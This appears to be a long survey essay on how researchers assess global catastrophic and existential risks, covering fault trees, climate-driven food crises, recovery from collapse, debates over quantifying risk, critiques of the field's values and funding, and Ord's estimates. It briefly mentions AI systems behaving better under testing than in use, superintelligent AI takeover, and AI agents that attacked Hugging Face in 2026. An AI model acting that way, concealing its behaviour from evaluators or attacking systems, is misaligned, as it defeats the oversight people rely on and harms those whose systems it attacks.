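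Barrett and Baum had earlier applied fault trees and event trees to the possibility that a superintelligent AI takes over. Koessler and Schuett think such trees may be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe could come from interactions between technology, companies and governments rather than from the failure of separate parts. In engineering, an analyst can estimate how often a valve fails by testing thousands of valves. Tests of an AI system may be less reliable, because the system could behave better during a test than in use.

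Chin uses terms from risk standards to trace paths from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. There are different precautions for each link, such as checking who uses a model or protecting it better from theft. Koessler and Schuett say that even their full set of techniques is not enough for catastrophic AI risks, and that companies should also test their models directly for dangerous abilities and tendencies.

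## Climate change and the failure of connected systems

Climate change is hard to treat as a single hazard with a single probability, because the world is already warming and the worst harm would probably come less from the heat itself than from its effects on food, health and politics. Jehn and colleagues found an emerging consensus that a climate catastrophe would involve several stresses that make one another worse. Some researchers therefore start with the systems that keep people alive and ask what could make them fail.

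Lists of hazards are still common. The Global Challenges Foundation's report for 2026 covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and asteroids, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). Readers can easily miss that several of these hazards could cause mass death the same way, by ruining harvests.

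### Starting from what could fail

Two papers from 2018, both since reprinted, set out the alternative. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) describe a catastrophe by which critical system breaks, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent it. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the carbon cycle, food supplies and electricity networks. In a large asteroid impact, the critical system would be the food supply, dust in the atmosphere would spread the damage, and the failure would be the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid.

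A crop failure in one region can become a global catastrophe only if something carries the damage further. The damage can travel through natural systems such as winds and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. These routes can combine, as when an infected passenger boards a plane.

The reason for a failure determines the remedy. The same virus could cause a pandemic because governments failed to monitor animal diseases, or because a laboratory released it by accident. The virus would attack the same organs and spread along the same air routes either way, but preventing the pandemic would require better veterinary surveillance in the first case and safer laboratories in the second.

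Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, concentrate on society's weaknesses. They write existential risk as

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

An earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings can collapse. The formula cannot be used for calculation, because nobody can measure the vulnerability of civilisation in units, but it does imply that halving vulnerability would lower the risk as much as halving the hazard. Liu and colleagues accept that this fails for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable, because no preparation would help anyone survive them.

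They sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for regular food. Some come from inaction, such as the lack of public investment in emergency food sources, and others are by-products of action, such as planting the same few crops everywhere. People also maintain some on purpose. For example, a government that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a higher risk of accidental war to strengthen deterrence.

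Liu and colleagues use "boring apocalypses" to mean slow collapses, in which a small shock can finish off a society that has long been weakening. They worry that policymakers who adopt a technical fix for one hazard will think they have solved the whole problem. Their examples of vulnerability include biological ageing, distrust of government and social norms that favour large families. But a scheme this broad could include almost anything, and gives little help in deciding which weaknesses matter most.

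### Amplification and latent risk

*Systemic risk* is the potential for individual failures to spread until a whole system fails. The complexity researchers Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam illustrate it with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

Suppose each of the hundred loose ladders has a 1% chance of falling in a given year. On average one falls each year, and the chance of losing all hundred in the same year is practically zero. If the tied ladders have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of falling together, the average loss drops to one ladder a century, but losing all of them becomes a real possibility. Anyone who judged the tied ladders by a few decades of experience would think them safe.

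World trade prevents many local famines, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food from a country with a good one. But a large enough shortage can spread through the same trade links.

*Amplification* is the process by which a hazard causes much more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost the world billions of dollars in lost trade. If each unit of damage causes a further fraction f of a unit, which causes more in turn, the total is

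1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f).

If f is 0.5, the total damage is twice the initial damage, and if f is 0.9, it is ten times the initial damage. If f reaches 1, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it.

*Latent risk* is dormant under present conditions but becomes active under others. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, the warming it had been masking would return quickly, which is called *termination shock*. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that spraying might therefore improve the most likely outcome while making the worst outcome worse. Jehn and colleagues report that some researchers consider a termination shock unlikely.

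The food supply has examples of all four parts of the risk.

| Part of the risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Heat and drought ruin several harvests |
| Amplification | Governments stop exports and prices rise |
| Vulnerability | Most people depend on a few crops and a few exporting countries |
| Latent risk | Farmers depend on fertiliser that survivors of a collapse could not make |

The world may have become more vulnerable to large shocks as countries have grown more connected, more alike and more dependent on complex technology. Airlines carried about 2 billion passengers in 2000 and over 4 billion in 2019, which gives a new disease more chances to spread. But the same changes have made countries richer and small shocks easier to survive, and nobody has measured the overall effect.

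### How much warming to expect

Kemp and colleagues called the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They asked for research on warming of 3°C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100, which is well beyond international targets. They argued that at such temperatures the effects become much less certain and self-reinforcing warming becomes much more likely.

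Warming of 3°C is still possible under existing policies. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues cited a range of 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C this century, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out all their pledges. In either case, warming would have about a one in three chance of exceeding the estimate.

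Part of the uncertainty comes from *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. This is still the standard range. If carbon dioxide were the only influence on temperature, the eventual warming would be

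S × log₂(C/280),

where S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is the preindustrial level. With C at 500, the warming would be 2.5°C if S is 3, but 3.8°C if S is 4.5. Governments can limit C by cutting emissions, but they have no control over S.

High values of climate sensitivity are more likely than equally extreme low ones, so the distribution has a fat tail. Kemp and colleagues put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C at 18%. This seems too high, since the IPCC considers a value above 4°C unlikely and one above 5°C very unlikely.

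Warming could also cause further warming by releasing more greenhouse gases, for instance from thawing permafrost or a drying Amazon forest. In one simulation, very high carbon dioxide levels broke up the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues describe such feedbacks as largely speculative, but argue that the uncertainty is a reason to study them.

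### The dispute over worst cases

Kemp and colleagues expect any mass death from climate change to come mainly from famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by insects and other carriers. They also want researchers to study how these dangers interact. A failed harvest might force people to leave their homes, for example, and their arrival elsewhere might worsen an existing conflict. (Kemp and colleagues reserve the term "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of humanity, and call the loss of a tenth "global decimation".)

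About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. By 2070 the number could be around 2 billion, many of them in countries whose governments are already fragile.

The figure of 2 billion measures exposure, not deaths. Some people would move, and those who could afford to would adapt. The projection also assumes rapid population growth and about 2.8°C of warming by 2070, which is faster warming than the Environment Programme now expects. It therefore describes a bad case, though large numbers of people would probably still face dangerous heat with less warming.

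Later in 2022, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that researchers should study worst cases, but argued that scientists and the public already give them priority. They added that exaggerating the likelihood of calamity carries its own risks. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke gave the example of United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, who had described the world as "firmly on track to an unlivable world".

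Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintained that researchers neglect catastrophic climate risks. They objected to measuring the amount of such research by how often an IPCC report used high-emissions scenarios. A study can assume high emissions and still examine only one direct effect, such as lower crop yields.

Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, took a similar view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios*. He thought that Kemp and colleagues had overlooked some studies of high emissions, but agreed that these mostly covered direct effects rather than how one crisis leads to another. Similarly, a review of research on climate and health found that only 189 of 2,143 papers (9%) discussed more extreme health effects or wider crises such as famine,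 conflict and migration.

Both sides therefore seem to be right about different things. Scientists have often studied very high emissions but have done much less work on how societies might break down. That work is needed for moderate warming too, because a fragile society could fail at well below 3°C of warming.

### From failed harvests to hunger

Food shortage is probably the most important way climate change could cause a catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues report that a 2021 review of possible feedback loops identified food insecurity as the most worrying.

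The chain could begin with several bad harvests in the same year. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of four major maize regions, which found that the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. These regions account for 87% of the world's maize exports, not 87% of production as Kemp and colleagues say. If the risk stayed at 7% a year and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such loss in a decade would be 52%. The 86% figure is probably too high as a forecast, because farmers would have decades to change crops and planting dates before warming reached 4°C.

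After a poor harvest, the supply of grain for export depends on how governments respond. Suppose exporting countries grow 30 of every 100 tonnes of the world's grain and sell half of their crop abroad. Their harvest then falls by 10%. They first keep their own consumption steady and export the rest, but their governments later become nervous and halve those exports.

| | Normal year | After the bad harvest | After the export limits |
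|---|---|---|---|
| World harvest | 100 tonnes | 97 tonnes | 97 tonnes |
| Grain exported | 15 tonnes | 12 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| Grain kept by exporting countries | 15 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 21 tonnes |
| Supply in a country that normally imports half its grain | 100% | 90% | 70% |

The world has lost only 3% of its grain, but a country that relies on imports for half its supply has lost 30%. The exporting countries have 40% more grain than they normally use. If countries had shared the loss evenly, each would have 97% of its usual supply.

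Governments behaved in much this way in 2007 and 2008. India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales of rice, importing countries rushed to buy, and the world price roughly tripled within months, even though the rice harvest was good. Each government was trying to protect its own people, but together they made the crisis worse.

A crisis like that would fall far short of a global catastrophe. Stored grain can cover much of one bad year, and people could eat some of the grain that normally goes to animals, which is about a third of the world's total. Even the smallest nuclear war in Xia and colleagues' model left about 250 million people without food. To kill 830 million, a climate-related shortage would have to be much larger, last for years, or coincide with another disaster.

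In a longer shortage, people would need other foods. In one simulation, researchers at ALLFED found that seaweed farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food demand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war. Much of the seaweed would go to animal feed and biofuel, because people can eat only a limited amount of it. The main constraint was how quickly people could build the farms.

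The 45% is what is physically possible if governments and companies cooperate during a disaster. After one or two bad harvests, releasing stored grain and using less for animals and fuel would be quicker than producing emergency foods. Emergency foods would be more useful if crops kept failing. Neither solution would help people who could not afford the food or whose suppliers refused to sell it.

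### Whether a collapse would be permanent

If such failures spread far enough, the world economy might no longer be able to feed most people. That would be a global catastrophe, and it would also be an existential one if the survivors could never rebuild.

The number of survivors is a reason for optimism. If only 1% of humanity survived, 83 million people would remain, many times more than were alive when farming began. The population would return to its present size in about 460 years if it grew by 1% a year, or about 4,600 years if it grew by 0.1%. Both periods are short compared with the 200,000 years or more that our species has existed. The survivors would also have books, refined metal and domesticated crops, which the first farmers lacked.

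Survivors of a global collapse would find it harder to rebuild industry than people found it to build it the first time. Coal helped to power the Industrial Revolution, but people have already used most of the fossil fuel that is easy to reach. People also forget simpler methods as industries become more complex. Large farming societies arose only in the stable climate of the last 12,000 years, and warming would continue to affect survivors long after industry had stopped. Climate change could therefore prevent recovery from a disaster with another cause, such as a nuclear war.

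A collapse could also lead to extinction in stages. Without modern farming and transport, the survivors might end up in small, isolated groups. A group needs enough people to avoid inbreeding, and perhaps many more to farm, defend itself and pass on skills. If a group became too small, it might keep shrinking until nobody was left.

Past collapses are an uncertain guide to a global one, because most were regional, so people elsewhere still had working societies, and some famous examples are in doubt. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island, where the inhabitants supposedly cut down too many palms and ran out of food, but a study of ancient DNA published in 2024 found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived.

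Recovery seems more likely than permanent collapse, because only one group of survivors would have to succeed at some point over thousands of years. This argument is weaker if a shared obstacle, such as a lack of accessible fuel or an unstable climate, could hold back every group.

### Protection without probabilities

Nobody can yet use this approach to calculate how likely climate change is to kill a tenth of humanity. An event tree would need the probabilities that warming exceeds 3°C, that harvests then fail for several years, that governments stop trading food, and that enough people starve. Climate scientists can estimate the first, and crop models provide some evidence about the second, but there are hardly any data on how governments and hungry populations would behave in a worldwide shortage lasting years.

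Feedback makes the calculation even harder. Hunger might cause a war that ruins the next harvest, but an event tree runs in only one direction. In the formula for amplification, raising f from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the total damage from 5 to 20 times the initial damage, and nobody knows f for the world economy nearly that precisely.

A diagram of possible causes can also make a disaster seem more likely than it is. An arrow from drought to war shows that one might lead to the other, but not how often it does. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%.

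Kemp and colleagues admit that these risks are hard to quantify even with models. They suggest running standard disaster scenarios on existing models of complex systems, such as those built to study the 2008 financial crisis. This could show how large a food shortage a given shock would cause, though not how likely the shock is.

Defenders of the approach reply that researchers can use it to find useful precautions without knowing precise probabilities. For example, a way to produce food without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war. Avin and colleagues also recommend preparing to limit human contact in a pandemic and protecting digital systems against accidents and attacks. But they accept that a precaution that helps against several threats is not necessarily a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of the threats still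 matter.

The reply is right that planners can often manage with rougher numbers. Suppose emergency food would help in three independent disasters, with chances of 0.6%, 1% and 5% per century. The chance of at least one in a century is about 6.5%. Doubling the smallest figure raises the total only to 7.1%, but doubling the largest raises it to 11.4%, so planners would still need a reasonably accurate estimate for the most likely disaster.

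## The dispute over whether to use numbers, and whose values they carry

Planners can often use rough numbers, but some numbers are too poor even for rough planning. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) reviewed ways to estimate the risk of human extinction and found that none of the published estimates rested on a rigorous method. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded ten methods that researchers had used or could use.

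### Ten methods, graded

Beard and colleagues judged methods by four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports what nobody knows. Utility is how much its results help people choose and explain policies. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
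|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | Low | High |
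| Simple surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Surveys weighted by skill or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as the Delphi technique | High/medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

A *Bayesian network* extends a fault tree by letting the probability of each event depend on several others, so it can represent one fault that disables two safeguards at once. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet applied one directly to existential risk. In a *prediction market*, people trade bets on an event, and the price is used to estimate its probability. People who bet on extinction couldn't collect their winnings, but one proposed workaround was to let people trade access to survival shelters.

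The review also found faults that don't depend on the informal grades. About 45% of the sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Few of the people who gave estimates stated how unsure they were or reported any training in judging their own uncertainty. Many sciences accept expert opinion as evidence, and a few hours of such training can teach most people to judge their uncertainty reliably.

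Researchers also kept repeating weak figures when better ones existed. They often cited one estimate of super-eruption frequency that was higher than most others and that many volcanologists considered pessimistic. Several authors cited a probability of extinction from an unpublished 2006 working paper that Beard and colleagues could not find online.

A clear method doesn't guarantee a reliable answer either. Two research teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

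Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more, especially for AI. The 2022 forecasting tournament was a large test of that advice. It produced far better records of people's reasoning than earlier surveys, but the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of about eight. Structured elicitation can therefore show why people disagree without establishing who is right.

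### Baum's reply

Baum replied the same year and summarised his argument in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on both the chance that an event happens and the chance that its harm passes some minimum severity. Many of the figures in the review cover only the chance of the event. The probability also depends on where the minimum is set, which Beard and colleagues put at the collapse of civilisation and others at extinction.

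Baum also noticed that the better methods in the review were harder to use. If Very low counts as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, the three most accessible methods average 0.6 on the other criteria, those with medium accessibility average 1.4, those with low accessibility average 1.9, and the least accessible method scores 3. Weighted surveys are an exception because they take more work than simple surveys but score no better. The same three people gave all the grades, so their expectations may explain some of the pattern.

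Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in *Existential Risk Assessment* that they accepted this trade-off but thought the field could easily improve on both counts. The two positions are compatible because, although replacing a survey with a Bayesian network takes a lot of work, anyone who already has an estimate can write down the reasoning behind it and add a range. Beard and colleagues suspected that researchers often leave these out to protect their reputations, because a range looks less authoritative and an explicit argument is easier to attack.

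The two sides still seem to disagree about how often anyone needs a number. Baum argues that the size of a risk matters only when it affects a decision, and that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking however small the risk is. He adds that officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Beard and colleagues consider numbers necessary for setting priorities and for cases where reducing one risk increases another, as with research that could prevent a pandemic but could also cause one. Few precautions have no downside, so Baum's simplest case is rare, but he is right that many decisions would be the same across a wide range of estimates.

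They also differ over definitions. Baum treats an existential catastrophe as any event above a chosen severity. Beard and colleagues reply that such terms can be factual and also express a judgement about what is good or bad.

### For and against numbers

Carlsmith defended the use of numbers partly because vague words can hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

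The word "unlikely" is particularly unhelpful when the stakes are high, because it can mean 10% or one in a billion, and those two risks call for very different responses. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and that well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked this.

Carlsmith's other point was that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a government will normally pay $1 million to save a life, but refuses to spend $1 billion to halve the risk of a disaster that would kill 830 million people. If it is consistent, it must think the risk is below about 1 in 400,000. In practice it may be inconsistent, or doubt that the precaution would work. Stating a probability would at least show which explanation is correct.

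The case against numbers is mostly about how people use them. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord meant to show only the right order of magnitude, which could cover anything from about 5% to 50%. "One in six" is much easier to remember than that range. Similarly, Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens "initial guesses", but used them to calculate costs per life-year that look precise enough for a health budget.

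Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can check these estimates against a record of similar events. A bad estimate can therefore go uncorrected for decades, and people may choose between estimates by how famous their authors are. Beard and colleagues observe that one well-known person's judgement often persuades people more easily than a group's.

These arguments are stronger against numbers given alone than against numbers given with a statement of how good the evidence is. The IPCC uses one set of terms for how likely an outcome is and another for how confident its authors are in that judgement, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, a practice Beard and colleagues recommend. Under such a scheme, a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact by an asteroid wider than 1 km would carry high confidence as a long-run rate, and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe would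 carry low confidence. Readers could then compare the two estimates while seeing that they rest on different kinds of evidence.

### "Democratising Risk"

Confidence ratings don't resolve disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* that the field's standard methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Both worked in the field themselves, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre.

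In a version of the paper revised for a 2024 anthology, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the field's founding "techno-utopian approach" to transhumanism, *total utilitarianism* and *strong longtermism*. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximise total well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the far future.

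Such beliefs can enter a definition, as they did in Bostrom's later work. He counted as an existential catastrophe any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest possible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put such a future in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. Classing the two together suggests that both deserve to be prevented, though not that they are equally bad.

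They also criticise the approach for treating technological progress as inevitable, studying threats one at a time and relying on expected value when the probabilities are very uncertain.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these views are rare is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, but this doesn't show how many people outside the association share its views. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. They accept that an unusual view can be correct, but argue that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

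The main danger they see is "response risk", the chance that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe will do more harm than good. *Is existential risk a useless category*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström. A US president learns that somebody hidden in Germany has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity. If the future could contain 10^16 lives, that chance equals 10 billion expected deaths, so killing all 83 million people in Germany seems justified on expected value. Few people in the field would accept this conclusion, and such an attack might start a nuclear war. The example is a reason not to always act on expected value, but it is not a reason to stop studying extinction.

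A more realistic worry is that fear of catastrophe could justify surveillance or emergency powers. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, finds that researchers often assume that protecting people is good, or implicitly prefer maintaining order to risking messier political change.

Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers should:

- state the moral and factual assumptions behind each risk analysis;
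- separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of whether extinction would be bad;
- adopt better methods from disaster research and climate science;
- recruit people with more varied backgrounds and assumptions;
- find out what the public wants, through surveys and deliberation, and give a wider group of people a say in which policies to adopt.

A representative group of citizens would be well placed to decide how much surveillance to accept in exchange for a lower risk of bioterrorism. It would be less useful for estimating that risk, which requires technical knowledge. Democratic methods also can't include future people, which matters to longtermists.

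### Can the definition stand without its founders?

Some researchers welcomed the calls for democracy and a wider range of methods, and at least one had already proposed citizen juries. A common defence of the field is that people can study existential risk without accepting the ethics of the field's founders. Baum argued in a 2015 paper (listed in Baum's *Academic Publications*) that people can do a lot to prevent global catastrophes without appealing to benefits in the far future. Anyone who objects to the deaths of 830 million living people has a reason to prevent nuclear war.

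This defence works well for extinction and for global catastrophic risk, which researchers can define by a death toll, but less well for existential risk in its full sense. Greaves suggests that a loss of humanity's "potential", on the best understanding of the term, is theoretically equivalent to a loss of expected value. If so, people must decide what is valuable before they can tell whether a future without new technology is a catastrophe. They need not decide as Bostrom did, but two researchers with different values could then publish different probabilities for the "same" risk. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate facts from ethics is therefore sensible, and many estimates for particular hazards already follow it.

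Cremer and Kemp may also exaggerate how unified the field is. The third wave that Beard and Torres (2024) describe grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Cremer and Kemp answer that the alternatives have had much less influence and not produced their own definition of existential risk.

### Who writes and who pays

Jehn and colleagues found that most publications come from the United States and Britain, which supports the claim that authorship is concentrated. But transhumanism was only one of their ten clusters, so this narrow group of authors doesn't necessarily share one set of beliefs.

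Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute and finances many other projects. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had committed more than $100 million to projects on the long-term future. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, researchers lost this source of funding and became more dependent on the remaining donors.

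Whether donors influence the findings is harder to establish. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, they wrote that some senior colleagues had tried to stop it, partly for fear of losing grants. This is their account alone, and it describes researchers' fears rather than a funder's actions. Open Philanthropy also supported the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI risk than many of Open Philanthropy's own grantees do. But the funders' worries kept pathogen attacks out of the tournament's main discussion. Donors may influence the choice of research topics more than the findings.

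The field has become somewhat less dependent on private donors since 2021. Britain created a government institute for AI safety in 2023, and the US Congress ordered the National Academies' review of nuclear winter. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed catastrophic and existential risks for the US government under the 2022 Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for such assessments. Unlike private institutes, these officials answer to an elected government, though only that of one country.

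Researchers have also begun to survey the public more systematically, as Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) did in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Such surveys address part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint, but they give respondents no say in what researchers study or what governments do.

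## From estimates to priorities

Governments and donors can't work on every threat at once, so they need a way to compare them. The best-known attempt to put the threats on one scale is the table of estimates for the next hundred years in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with goals its makers did not intend | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
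| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources | 1 in 6 |

The figures are Ord's own judgements, reached after reviewing the evidence on each threat. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that he got his AI figure by multiplying two probabilities, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe if it arrives. Ord gave full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance, so his 1 in 1,000 estimate implies that only about one such war in 50 would permanently destroy humanity's potential. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said he had kept that estimate low because scientists knew of no way for a war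 with existing arsenals to cause extinction.

Ord meant his estimates only as orders of magnitude, so engineered pandemics might pose a greater risk than AI, but both would still rank above nuclear war and climate change.

In the 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He found it unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had risen or fallen, and he gave no new numbers because none of the estimates had moved far. Emissions were heading well below the worst standard scenario, partly because people had acted to cut them. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity, which showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than they feared.

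On the nuclear side, Russia had invaded Ukraine, an arms race looked likely, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. One of Ord's more hopeful points about AI, that language models were not inherently agents, has since weakened because companies have built many agents from them, including those that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

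### What goes into a ranking

The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on. Let P be the probability of a disaster, S the harm it would do, and M the amount people already spend on preventing it. If a 1% increase in spending removes e% of the risk, an extra dollar prevents an expected harm of about

P × S × e/M.

The term e measures *tractability*, or how much difference effort makes. Dividing by M accounts for *neglect*, since an extra dollar usually achieves more where few people have done the obvious work.

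The table compares two hypothetical disasters. In this example, doubling the spending on either would remove 1% of its risk, and humanity would fully recover from the more likely one.

| | Likelier disaster | Extinction-level disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per century | 10% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 830 million | 8.3 billion |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 83 million | 41.5 million |
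| Expected loss, counting 100 billion future lives | 83 million | 542 million |
| Present spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected deaths among the living prevented by another $100 million | 8,300 | 415,000 |

Extinction would kill ten times as many living people as the smaller disaster, but in this example it is only a twentieth as likely, so it causes half as many expected deaths. It becomes the larger risk, by a factor of 6.5, if the comparison includes 100 billion future people, which is fewer than would be born over the next thousand years at the present rate. The last row doesn't depend on future people. It shows that money spent on addressing the extinction-level disaster would do 50 times as much good, because so little is being spent on it now.

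Ord estimated that humanity spends less than 0.001% of world output on measures aimed specifically at existential risks, so neglect could matter a great deal. But low spending may also mean that nobody knows how to spend more money effectively; for example, nobody has a credible way to prevent a super-eruption. Tractability is usually the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, and it affects a risk's priority as much as probability does.

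### How much the future adds

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second would kill only another 1% of humanity, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Bostrom quantified this idea in 2013. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10^16 × 10^−8, or 100 million, lives on average. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be the dominant consideration when people act out of impersonal concern for humanity.

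Some critics reject the ethics of this reasoning. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it would subject people now alive to a "dictatorship of future generations". In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value, but argues that the higher the risk of extinction, the harder it becomes to show that reducing it has astronomical value.

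Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. Bostrom's 10^16 lives would hardly ever come to exist.

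Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Every term in the sum contains that chance once, so the value of the future grows by the proportion fr/(1 − r). The gain is

v(1 − r)/r × fr/(1 − r) = fv.

Halving this century's risk r is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Cutting it from 20% to 10% raises the chance that humanity survives the century by 10 percentage points. If later centuries still carry a 20% risk, a surviving humanity can expect five centuries, including this one, so the expected gain is half a century. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but with a 2% risk in later centuries, survivors can expect 50 centuries, and the gain is again half a century.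 Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century.

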